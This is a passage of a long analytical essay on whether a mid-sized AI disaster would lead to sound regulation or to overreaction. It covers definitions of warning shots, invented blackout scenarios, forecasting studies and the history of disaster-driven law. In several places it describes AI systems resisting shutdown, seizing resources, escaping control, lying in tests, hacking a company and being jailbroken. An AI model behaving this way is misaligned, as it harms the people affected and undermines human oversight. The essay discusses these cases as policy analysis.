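# AI warning shots: whether a mid-sized disaster would lead to good governance or overreaction

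## What a warning shot is and what people hope it would do

In AI safety, a warning shot is an event, short of an irrecoverable catastrophe, that could lead people to take a larger AI danger seriously. The larger danger is usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control to AI systems. Many people who worry about these outcomes expect a warning shot at some point, and some are counting on one because they doubt that governments will pass strict AI laws otherwise. However, the laws passed in response might not be good.

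### Where the term comes from

The explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with the first use of the phrase in the AI safety literature. Christiano's contribution was to make it part of an argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), where it occurs twice in one sentence. But he doesn't define it, and he writes as if his readers already knew the figure of speech, so someone may well have used it before him.

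Christiano argues that training may fail to weed out AI systems that seek influence for themselves, because training rewards good performance and such systems have every reason to perform well. While they are weak, they make themselves useful, but occasionally one fails badly. He imagines an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that seizes resources when officials try to shut it down. People understand the problem in general terms, but they cannot pin down how large the overall risk is, and protection may be expensive, so they may not muster a response until they get a clear warning shot. Yet the post, which made the term known, also gives a reason to doubt that a warning shot will arrive. If engineers are good at fixing small failures, Christiano writes, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Meanwhile, society keeps growing more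 dependent on these systems, until it could not recover if many of them failed together.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, later defined a warning shot by its effect, as an event that changes the attitude of a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers. Under this definition, we can't ask whether warning shots change minds, because an event that doesn't change enough of them isn't a warning shot. The definition also sets a high bar. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and it is far from obvious that it changed many minds about worse pandemics to come.

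*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead defines a warning shot by its cause, as a public display of misalignment that does not threaten humanity's existence. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. This definition excludes an attack by a terrorist who uses an obedient model to design a pathogen, although such an attack might frighten governments more than any misaligned system. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that there would be no meaningful warning, and that a situation that seemed fine would very quickly become hopeless. The post's author thinks this assumption looks weaker now, partly because AI capabilities have turned out to be uneven. A system that is excellent at breaking into computers and mediocre at much else could do real damage long before any system could overpower everyone.

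### How large is "mid-sized"?

California's SB 53, a 2025 law regulating developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), sets a lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

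A comment under the LessWrong post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study that defined "strong" warning shots as those causing 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The death toll works as an upper limit for a mid-sized disaster, but the damage figure is too low, since plenty of hurricanes exceed it. A mid-sized disaster is therefore one that causes somewhere between about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and about 100,000 deaths, and from which society recovers. Chernobyl falls inside that range. In a podcast interview retold in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that it killed around 4,000 people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's terms. COVID-19, which Russell estimated killed twenty million people and cost sixteen trillion dollars, falls far outside the range.

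A near miss is an event that shows a danger but does little harm. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has used two nuclear accidents to distinguish near misses from disasters. In 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but nobody died. Seven years later a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. According to Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, a French report on his interview with the *Guardian*, Hinton thinks the Three Mile Island of AI was the break-in of July 2026, when nearly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

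Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, quotes Hinton as predicting such a disaster "either later this year or next year". Hinton has in mind an AI-powered attack that causes a huge power failure or takes down the financial system for an extended period, after which, he says, "we could recover". He gives no reasons for the date that anyone could check.

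Even a near miss can serve as a warning shot if it alarms the right people, but a disaster that kills thousands may not serve as one if most people blame something other than AI.

### The hope

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, another forum post, describes its author's former hope that a warning shot would wake politicians up and lead them to legislate for safety, bringing the risks down before it was too late. The author now doubts this, mainly because political groups no longer share a picture of the facts. Hinton's hope is more guarded. As Landymore reports it, a disaster "may be enough" to make people pay attention, and Hinton wants "world leaders other than Trump" to wake up.

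Gilman describes the companies racing to build human-level AI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the others do, though all of them might prefer that everyone stopped. Gilman reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to, but nobody has agreed. A company that stops alone falls behind and changes little, so the restraint has to come from governments, which have so far had to rely on forecasts that other experts dispute. A disaster would give every government the same evidence on the same day.

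The bluntest statement of this hope comes second-hand from inside the industry. Russell has said that the head of one leading AI company told him privately that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* gives the reason in Russell's words: "Because that would get governments to regulate." In Gilman's fuller account, the executive thinks governments will not step in before such a disaster, and that without one they will not act until something larger and irreversible happens. Russell has not named the executive and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but he has told the story consistently at least twice. Gilman concludes from it that the industry's leaders as a whole have accepted that a disaster is needed, but one anonymous remark is weak evidence for that.

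The argument for hoping for a warning shot is simple, though it sounds monstrous. A disaster that killed 4,000 people would kill one in two million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. If the laws that followed cut the probability of human extinction by more than one in two million, fewer people would die in expectation than if the disaster had never happened. That reduction looks very small to anyone who puts the risk of extinction at several per cent.

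The response to a disaster could also make extinction more likely. If it raises the probability by one in two million, the expected toll doubles to 8,000. The executive's remark depends on four claims: that governments will not act beforehand, that a recoverable disaster will come before an irrecoverable one, that governments will then act, and that what they do will make things safer. As Russell tells it, the executive takes the last claim for granted. A reader who commented on Gilman's essay questioned it, asking why anyone would expect a society to govern a technology well in an emergency if it does not practise governing it and cuts the funding of the experts it would need. Christiano's post raises a similar worry. He expected popular pushes for reform that would generally be badly aimed, and thought that states which really slowed AI development would fall behind economically and militarily.

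### Six things that could follow

Suppose that one January, an AI agent that a contractor uses to balance supply and demand on a regional power grid starts disconnecting substations and locks the engineers out. Several million people lose power for nine days, and two thousand die, most of them from cold or because medical equipment stops. This event and its six sequels are invented.

The first is *neglect*. A parliamentary committee holds hearings, the contractor settles with the families, and an inquiry blames a badly configured password system. A year later, other grids run the same agent with the same permissions.

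*Targeted reform* addresses the cause of the disaster, imposes burdens proportionate to the risk, and is open to later review. Here, parliament requires independent tests for any AI agent that can operate grid equipment, and a manual cut-off that the agent cannot reach. Developers must report similar failures within three days, and parliament reviews the whole scheme after three years.

*Over-restriction* means limiting a technology in ways that do more harm than they prevent. For example, Parliament might respond to the blackout by banning machine learning from all "essential services". Hospitals would then switch off the software that spots sepsis early, and within a few years more people would have died because of the ban than because of the blackout.

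An *illiberal response* weakens civil liberties or the checks on those in power. For example, a government declares an emergency and, to find saboteurs, gives the interior ministry access to everything citizens type into AI services. The ministry soon uses this access to find journalists too, and the government never fully lifts the emergency.

*Captured rules* serve the regulated firms rather than the public. For example, after an AI model causes a blackout, lawyers for the three largest AI companies might draft a licensing rule that requires a type of testing centre only those companies own. The company whose model caused the blackout would get its licence automatically, while a small competitor with a safer product would close.

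The last possibility is a *faster race*. Intelligence officials suspect that a rival state tampered with the agent. They cannot prove it, but the government doubles its spending on military AI and waives the safety tests that would slow the work down. The rival sees this and does the same.

Real responses would mix these. A government could use emergency powers to rush through a licensing scheme that serves the companies it regulates, while also accelerating its military programme. A single law could contain targeted reforms in one chapter and concessions to industry in the next.

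### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a good response from a bad one.

One test of a response is whether it addresses the cause of the disaster. In the invented case, the cause was an agent that controlled physical equipment and that people had no way to cut off. An age limit for chatbots might be a good idea, but it would not fix that problem. The test can be applied only once investigators know the cause, which they often won't in the first weeks after a disaster.

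To judge whether a measure's cost is proportionate, it should be compared with the future harm the measure would prevent. The two thousand deaths matter here as evidence of how large that harm could be. A rule that costs more than the blackout did can still be worth adopting if it prevents ten worse ones.

One test of a response to a warning shot is whether a later government can undo it. Lawmakers in a hurry make mistakes, and a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it, prompts them to review it. But a law that is easy to undo is also easy for lobbyists to get repealed once the public has lost interest. Some decisions about AI cannot be undone. If a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, no government can recall it.

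An agency that can order a company to switch off a model can also use that power to favour one company over another or punish a critic of the government. So it matters a good deal whether a court can overrule the agency, whether the legislature sees its decisions, and whether it has to publish its reasons.

### Why people would disagree about the verdict

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still reach similar conclusions when they apply the tests of cause, reversibility and oversight. They will disagree about cost, because the harm a measure prevents depends on how dangerous AI is.

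A long halt to AI development shows this best. Let *p* be the probability that AI causes extinction without a halt, *r* the share of that risk the halt removes, and *C* the number of people who die because the halt delays useful inventions. Counting only people alive now, the halt saves lives in expectation if *p* × *r* × 8 billion is greater than *C*. In an invented example, the halt lasts ten years, removes a fifth of the risk, and delays medical advances that would have prevented three million deaths a year. *C* is then 30 million, and the expected lives saved equal the lives lost when *p* is about 1.9%.

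Actual estimates fall well above and well below that line. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Russell told a panel that some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%, and that engineers at leading laboratories had told him 60 or 70%. At 15%, the halt in the example saves 240 million lives in expectation, eight times as many as it loses. The sceptics in the study described in the LessWrong comment started from an estimate of 0.10%. At that figure the halt saves 1.6 million lives and loses 30 million, which makes it a terrible overreaction. According to the comment, even an escalating series of warning shots with 100,000 deaths would raise these sceptics' estimate only to 0.25%. The halt would then save 4 million lives, so they would still regard it as a blunder.

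The value of *r* is just as open to dispute. A halt in one country may remove very little risk if its rivals carry on. If *r* is 2% rather than 20%, the halt fails even for someone who puts *p* at 15%, since it would save 24 million lives. So a person can be very afraid of AI and still oppose a national pause. Others would reject the formula itself, because they would count future generations or because they distrust any policy based on multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers.

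People are similarly split over milder proposals. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to pace their progress. Russell responded in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that merely slowing down is like heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that no AI system can pass until its developer has shown that it is safe, as with aeroplanes and medicines, and he reads Amodei's essay as asking for that too. In the same interview he said, with regret, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei and that President Trump considered AI risk a hoax. Russell sees a slowdown alone as close to neglect, but someone who holds the view he attributes to Trump would call his barrier a wild overreaction.

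Mint contrasts Russell with Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel and does not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". Both could be right, because her forecast covers five years and his figures have no stated deadline. Erfani also wants work on the risks to start before it is too late.

Some responses to the blackout are bad at any value of *p*, whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 60%. Examples are a surveillance power that does nothing about rogue agents on power grids and a licence that exempts the company whose model caused the blackout. A cheap manual cut-off is worth having at either level of risk.

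## Whether people would read a disaster as a warning about AI

The executive in Russell's story assumes that governments would regulate after a Chernobyl-scale disaster. For that to happen, enough people would have to conclude that AI caused the disaster and that stronger AI could cause a worse one. Many disasters would not lead people to both conclusions.

### Eight conditions

Some advocates of a halt to AI development have drawn up eight conditions that an event must meet to work as a warning. It must be *likely* enough to happen, and *timely*, coming while governments can still prevent the larger catastrophe. It must be *visceral*, so that people feel it, and *sudden*, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly. It must be *unexpected*, because someone who fully predicted an event has no reason to think again when it happens. People must *attribute* it to AI, whether or not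 they are right. It must produce a *backlash* against further AI development. Finally, a worked-out policy *response* with well-placed advocates must be available. As the history of industrial accidents shows, this last condition depends on what people have prepared beforehand and hardly at all on the kind of disaster, so it isn't useful for comparing disasters.

The list is demanding because an event has to meet all eight conditions. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all eight would hold about 17% of the time. In reality the conditions are not independent, and two of them are hard to meet together, because the more likely an event is, the more people will have predicted it and the less it will surprise them.

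The list also counts only restraint on AI development as success. If governments respond to an engineered outbreak by screening orders for synthetic DNA, the warning counts as a failure because the screening protects society from AI's effects but lets AI development continue. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the next outbreak would call the same rule a targeted reform. The people who drew up the list believe that AI more intelligent than all humans would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's understanding, so they think a better-protected world is still doomed if it keeps building such AI. A reader who doesn't share that belief can still use the list, but a disaster that doesn't meet its criteria might still lead to good law.

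### A pandemic made with AI's help

The most commonly discussed case is a pandemic that someone starts with an AI model's help. AI systems have already increased the number of people who could develop dangerous pathogens. Developers' safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model. A pandemic would also be frightening and fast, and it would surprise most people.

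COVID-19 was all of these things. It caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since bought surprisingly little protection against the next pandemic, such as mask stockpiles, wastewater monitoring, and better air filtration. A mid-sized outbreak that killed 50,000 people worldwide would kill fewer people than an ordinary flu season, so something besides the death toll would have to alarm people, perhaps an unfamiliar illness or a confession from whoever released it.

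Attributing a disaster to AI is the step most likely to fail. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza came from. Even if investigators proved that a new pathogen came from a laboratory, they would still have to show that whoever made it needed an AI model. Epidemiology can't establish that, and the pathogen may carry no trace of AI design.

The developer's records might show whether AI was involved in a disaster, if the culprit used a model that runs on a company's servers. But companies may soon delete conversations unless their filters flag them as dangerous, and a filter that failed to stop the misuse may also have failed to flag it. The company would also have a motive to keep quiet. The public is less likely to learn of AI's role the more competent the attacker is, because a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and several companies'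 models, so that no single conversation looked alarming, or could avoid monitored models altogether.

Even if investigators proved AI's role in the outbreak, a backlash against AI might not follow, because people have long expected AI to help medicine, and scientists would probably be using it to design the vaccine. Companies and health ministries could argue that the outbreak was a reason to build better biological AI sooner. Ministers might also spend two years on hospitals and supply chains while AI developers carried on much as before, and the chance to act might have passed by the time anyone had attention to spare for AI.

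### A cyberattack on infrastructure

The second case is an attack in which criminals or a hostile state use AI to disable essential services such as power, water or payments. Such an attack is likely, given the precedents. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking operation in which its coding agent had done most of the work on its own, and in 2025 and 2026 attackers used AI coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies. Defenders may get the best models first and fix weak points before anyone exploits them, but nobody knows yet whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

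How strongly people react to an attack depends less on its sophistication than on whether it disrupts their daily lives. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was technically impressive but drew little attention outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals held Colonial Pipeline's billing systems to ransom. They never touched the controls of the pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, but the company stopped pumping. Drivers queued for petrol and hoarded it, and the White House stepped in.

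Cyberattacks may not be sudden or surprising enough for people to read them as a warning about AI. They may get worse gradually, with no single moment when everyone notices, and experts and film-makers have predicted them for decades. When an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody could confirm at first whether AI had played a part, and the event fitted what people already expected. To surprise anyone, an attack would have to do unusual damage or reveal an ability that people did not think AI had.

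A cyberattack is easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic is. In the Mexican case, the speed at which the attackers changed their code revealed that they were using AI, and Anthropic itself reported the misuse in its case. However, AI use is now so common among hackers that it will almost certainly play some part in the next serious attack, which makes such an attack a weaker warning about AI. Once every attack involves AI, as every attack now involves a computer, people will have no more reason to blame AI than to blame computers.

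A backlash would also compete with pressure to buy more AI for defence and with anger at the attacker. Anthropic publicly raised the question of why it kept releasing models that hackers could misuse, and answered that the same abilities made its model crucial to cyber defence. If a rival state blacked out a city during a military crisis, few people would focus that week on how companies train language models. People might stop accepting the defensive argument if attacks kept succeeding, but by then the warning would be a long series of attacks, which fails the test of suddenness.

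### A conclusion, not an observation

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes a warning shot as a conclusion rather than an observation. In the invented blackout, people observe that the power went off and that an AI agent had locked the engineers out. To treat this as a warning about human extinction, they have to infer that the agent was pursuing an aim its makers did not intend, that other systems built in the same way share the fault, and that a stronger system with that fault could do something irreversible. Anyone who doubts one of these inferences can explain the blackout another way. The inquiry that blamed a badly configured password system may have been honest, since the system may really have been badly configured.

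*Will there be warning shots?* offers some evidence that people might not read a disaster as a warning about AI. The August 2025 page is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. It recalls that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the page describes the response as "a collective shrug". People could dismiss the results because the models misbehaved only some of the time, the tests were contrived, and the models may have been just playing a role. Each new incident also looks only slightly worse than the last, so it isn't news.

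One of these excuses, that such things happen only inside a laboratory, no longer holds, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a real company. But a determined sceptic can still point out that the agents were taking a hacking test.

Gwern's argument is more plausible as a warning against relying on the event alone than as a claim that events never change minds. People who heard about Chernobyl also had to infer something about other reactors, and many did, although Western operators could truthfully reply that theirs were built differently. But people need an explanation of what an event means, and they are more likely to accept one that somebody has already used to predict the event.

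### Why a clear disaster might implicate the wrong systems

*Will there be warning shots?* also makes the stronger claim that the disasters people understand best will be poor evidence about superintelligence. A system that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt and leave survivors to learn from it. So any AI disaster that people survive and can explain will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and the lesson they draw from it will probably be about weak systems.

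If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards and used its advice to make a bioweapon, developers could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so trusted companies should be allowed to move faster. They could also say that the trick worked only because the model was not smart enough to detect it, so the remedy is a smarter model. Both replies address this disaster but lead towards the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

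The site adds that AI companies would struggle to learn even from an accident they took seriously. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to silver-plated wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, and saw how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse, so they could redesign the spacecraft. When an AI model does something alarming, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. If that is right, even a willing government will find it hard to write a targeted reform after an AI disaster, because such a reform has to address the cause.

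The argument depends heavily on a sharp divide between weak systems that blunder and strong systems that win. A system in between could act too early, because it misjudges its chances or because it expects its developer to replace it soon with a model that has different aims, in which case waiting would gain it nothing. AI abilities are also uneven, so such in-between systems may exist. People would learn a good deal about a system's successors from its failed attempt. Nobody knows how likely such an attempt is, but it is possible.

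The site also concedes that a weak system's disaster could lead to strong restraint, for a discouraging reason. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to justify a ban. Similarly, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. A ban could happen this way even if the public drew the wrong conclusion from the disaster or didn't think carefully about it.

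### How far beliefs would move

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an event should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The rule is then:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a blackout is twice as likely in a world where AI will eventually cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't, seeing that blackout should double our estimate of the odds of catastrophe. If it is equally likely in both worlds, our estimate should stay the same, however many people died.

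For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people how much they would change their views. In April and May 2023 they recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts. The worried participants were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

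All participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and the median worried participant at 25%. After eight weeks of discussion the medians were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap had hardly narrowed.

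Participants then said what their estimate would be if certain things happened by 2030, in the three versions of the question below. The LessWrong comment about this study mixes up two of them. It gives 0.25% as the sceptics' estimate after a series of disasters that kills 100,000 people, but that figure comes from the question about a single disaster.

| What happens by 2030 | Time suggested for the answer | Median sceptic's estimate | Median worried participant's estimate |
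|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two AI disasters within three years: the first kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and the second kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same two disasters | 1 hour | 1.3% | 17% |

In the single-disaster case, the sceptic's odds go from 1 to 999 to 1 to 399, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The worried participant's odds go from 1 to 3 to about 1 to 2.1, a ratio of 1.4. So the sceptics treated the disaster as stronger evidence than the worried group did, and the two groups still end up far apart because of their different starting estimates.

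The ratio of 2.5 is easier to understand alongside the median sceptic's estimate that the single disaster had a 3% chance of happening by 2030. Combining these medians, which may come from different people, implies that such a disaster happens in about 7.5% of the futures that end in an AI catastrophe and 3% of those that don't. So these sceptics thought that even if AI did destroy humanity by 2100, there would probably be no such disaster in the 2020s, which is reasonable to believe when the catastrophe could be seventy years away.

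Moving someone from 0.10% to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about 111. Five disasters with a ratio of 2.5 each would bring them to about 9%, but only if each gave independent evidence. A second disaster of the same kind would surprise people less than the first, so it would change their estimate less.

The two escalating disasters have a ratio of about 3.2 in the ten-minute version and 13 in the one-hour version. At 1.3%, the hypothetical ten-year halt would save about 21 million lives but lead to 30 million deaths. So the sceptics would still reject it, but by a much smaller margin than at 0.25%.

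These numbers are fragile because each group had eleven people, who were predicting their own reactions to something that hasn't happened. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that people may imagine different events when reading the same question. A worried participant may picture a system that resists being shut down, while a sceptic may picture an accident that barely meets the definition.

The study probably overstates, in one respect, how far a real disaster would move people. Under the rules for the one-hour question, a disaster counted only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed it would not have happened without recent advances in AI. Participants could therefore assume that those advances were necessary for the disaster, but after a real pandemic people might never establish whether they were.

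The death toll seems to matter less than what the event reveals. The study also included a question about a finding that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. This finding need not involve any deaths, but in the ten-minute version it raised the median sceptic's estimate to 0.25%, the same level as the disaster that killed 10,000 people. Among the questions about events before 2030, the most informative one for each group, taking into account how likely the event was, concerned whether people like themselves would change their minds. These people were other superforecasters for the sceptics and a handful of AI safety researchers for the worried group. The response to a real disaster may therefore depend a lot on what a few trusted people say about it.

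### The case that society will respond anyway

The low figures may also reflect the sceptics' expectation that governments would react. Someone who thinks a disaster would lead to strict controls could be badly frightened by it and still raise their estimate only slightly, because the estimate already allows for those controls. One sceptic wrote that humans have a much stronger collective sense of self-preservation than the worried group seemed to think. In *Conditional Trees*, a companion study, superforecasters rated a question about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an "ineffectual response" as the most informative. This suggests seeing governments fail to react would alarm them more than the deaths alone.

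The worried group's answers suggest the same thing. With ten minutes to think, they said that escalating disasters would raise the risk of extinction to 37%. With an hour, their median was 17% if the disasters happened and about 23% if they didn't, so on reflection they seem to have seen the disasters as a sign that extinction was slightly less likely, most likely because they expected people to respond to them. On the related question about models that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, some of them said that clear evidence of danger would lead to better policy.

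Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) makes the fullest case that society would respond strongly as AI became visibly powerful. If he is right, much of the discussion of warning shots wrongly assumes that the public will ignore AI until a disaster happens. People would demand rules as they noticed AI taking over their work and making decisions about their lives, long before anyone persuaded them that it could cause extinction.

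Most disasters that lead to safety laws threaten factory workers or passengers, so politicians can wait for one to happen before they act. An AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too, and once they understand that, they might treat AI more like a hostile power than an unsafe factory. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously on the word of physicists, before anybody had detonated one.

The study contains some evidence for Barnett's view. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates while it was running, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, though no disaster had occurred. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Another went from 25% to 20% and wrote that the reaction had exceeded their already fairly high expectations.

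President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. When AI is visibly powerful, governments can respond strongly, but a change of government can undo that response while AI keeps getting more capable.

The nuclear example also suggests that fear among presidents and generals may lead to a faster race as easily as to restraint. Governments believed the physicists and built the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on how to do it.

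COVID-19 offers evidence for both sides. Governments closed schools and borders and paid for vaccines at extraordinary speed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society ignores large dangers. But as *Will there be warning shots?* points out, they did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. A ban would have affected few researchers and had only small downsides. *Will there be warning shots?* suggests that a ban may since have become even harder because the issue is more politicized. Governments did far more to respond to the emergency than to prevent another, a pattern that is tolerable for recurring dangers but would be fatal for one that could end humanity the first time.

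Barnett could therefore be right about how much governments will do, while Gwern is right that few people will draw the conclusion that worried researchers want them to. Voters don't need to expect extinction to support strict AI laws. They may care more about jobs, fraud or their children, and several sceptics in the study already considered a 1% risk of catastrophe far too high to accept. One of them thought governments had no reason to treat a 1% chance that most of humanity would die differently from a 25% chance. But laws passed for other reasons will mostly address other problems. In the year after the invented blackout, a parliament could pass an age limit for chatbots and a tax on data centres, and leave the same agent running the grid.

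## How industrial disasters become safety laws, and why some do not

Even when a disaster persuades people that something must change, lawmakers seldom have time to develop a new proposal, so they need one that already exists. Americans associate several of their drug, chemical and oil laws with one famous accident each, but in every case campaigners or legislators had been pushing the proposal, or something close to it, before the accident. The accident then gave it enough votes to pass. This is encouraging for anyone with a good proposal ready, but it also explains why some of these laws contain much that has little to do with the accident.

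### From accident to law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard account of how this process starts. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, it affects an identifiable place or group of people, and the public learns of it almost as soon as officials do. Companies and agencies usually hear about a problem first and can decide how to present it, or whether to mention it. They lose that advantage when a tanker runs aground and television crews arrive the same day. Groups that have been losing an argument for years can then reopen it.

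Attention by itself doesn't produce a law. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued in 1984 that a problem, a proposal and the politics have to come together. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains how the three differ. Attention to a problem can jump overnight, but proposals take years because researchers, congressional staff and interest groups have to argue over them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to enough of the people involved. Politicians also need a motive to act, which may come from a shift in the public mood or may be missing until an election replaces them. A policy window is the short period when all three conditions are met, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

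So people often work out a solution first, sometimes to a different problem, and then wait for an event they can use to promote it. Kingdon thought that politicians may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution already exists. If the hypothetical blackout happened tomorrow, parliament would choose among the drafts already in circulation, whether or not any of them concerned AI agents on power grids.

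Kingdon's theory is easy to fit to almost any outcome. If a law passes, we can say that somebody used the policy window, and if it doesn't, we can always find something that was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis raise this difficulty and cite a count of 311 serious applications of the theory between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. A theory that fits so many cases is probably more useful as a checklist before an event than as an explanation after it.

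Windows for passing safety laws close because people lose interest. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that Americans rarely focus on any one domestic problem for long, even a crucial one. At first, few people besides experts notice the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and some enthusiasm about solving it quickly. Once people find out what a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the problem gets only occasional attention for a long time, often while still unsolved.

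Downs based this cycle on his impression of the environmental debate. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. But in the five areas where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

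This is a crude measure, since it counts abolitions too, and a reorganisation can leave the policy unchanged. Still, it suggests that what a government sets up while people are paying attention can last after they stop. A new agency, even a badly designed one, has a budget, staff who want to keep their jobs and clients who expect its services.

### Who turns up at the hearings

Birkland compared what happened in Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, partly by studying who testified at hearings and what they talked about. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers, whose work a federal programme has supported since the late 1970s, proposed research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group pressing for prevention, so the hearings dealt mostly with relief for the latest victims. Oil spills set environmental groups against oil companies,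 and a big spill gave the environmental groups a temporary advantage. After a nuclear accident, however, supporters and opponents of nuclear power mostly continued their existing argument.

Four kinds of disaster are too few to prove that organised experts make the difference. People may also be less inclined to ask what went wrong after a hurricane because they saw it coming and expect another next year. But Birkland's explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the same amount of damage will lead to prevention in one field and compensation in another. AI looks more like oil than like earthquakes, because it has plenty of researchers with proposals but also some very rich companies that will oppose the ones they dislike.

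### Two drug disasters

American drug law shows how much a pending bill can matter. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Patients swallowed less than six gallons of it in total, and more than 100 of them died in September and October, many of them children with sore throats.

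No law required Massengill to test the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover the rest of it.

By then a bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. Legislators had settled most of their disagreements but still hadn't passed it. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. Its sponsors had meanwhile added a section requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This section is about the closest thing to a targeted reform in the record, because it addressed exactly what had gone wrong. A few inexpensive animal experiments would have shown that the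 elixir was poisonous.

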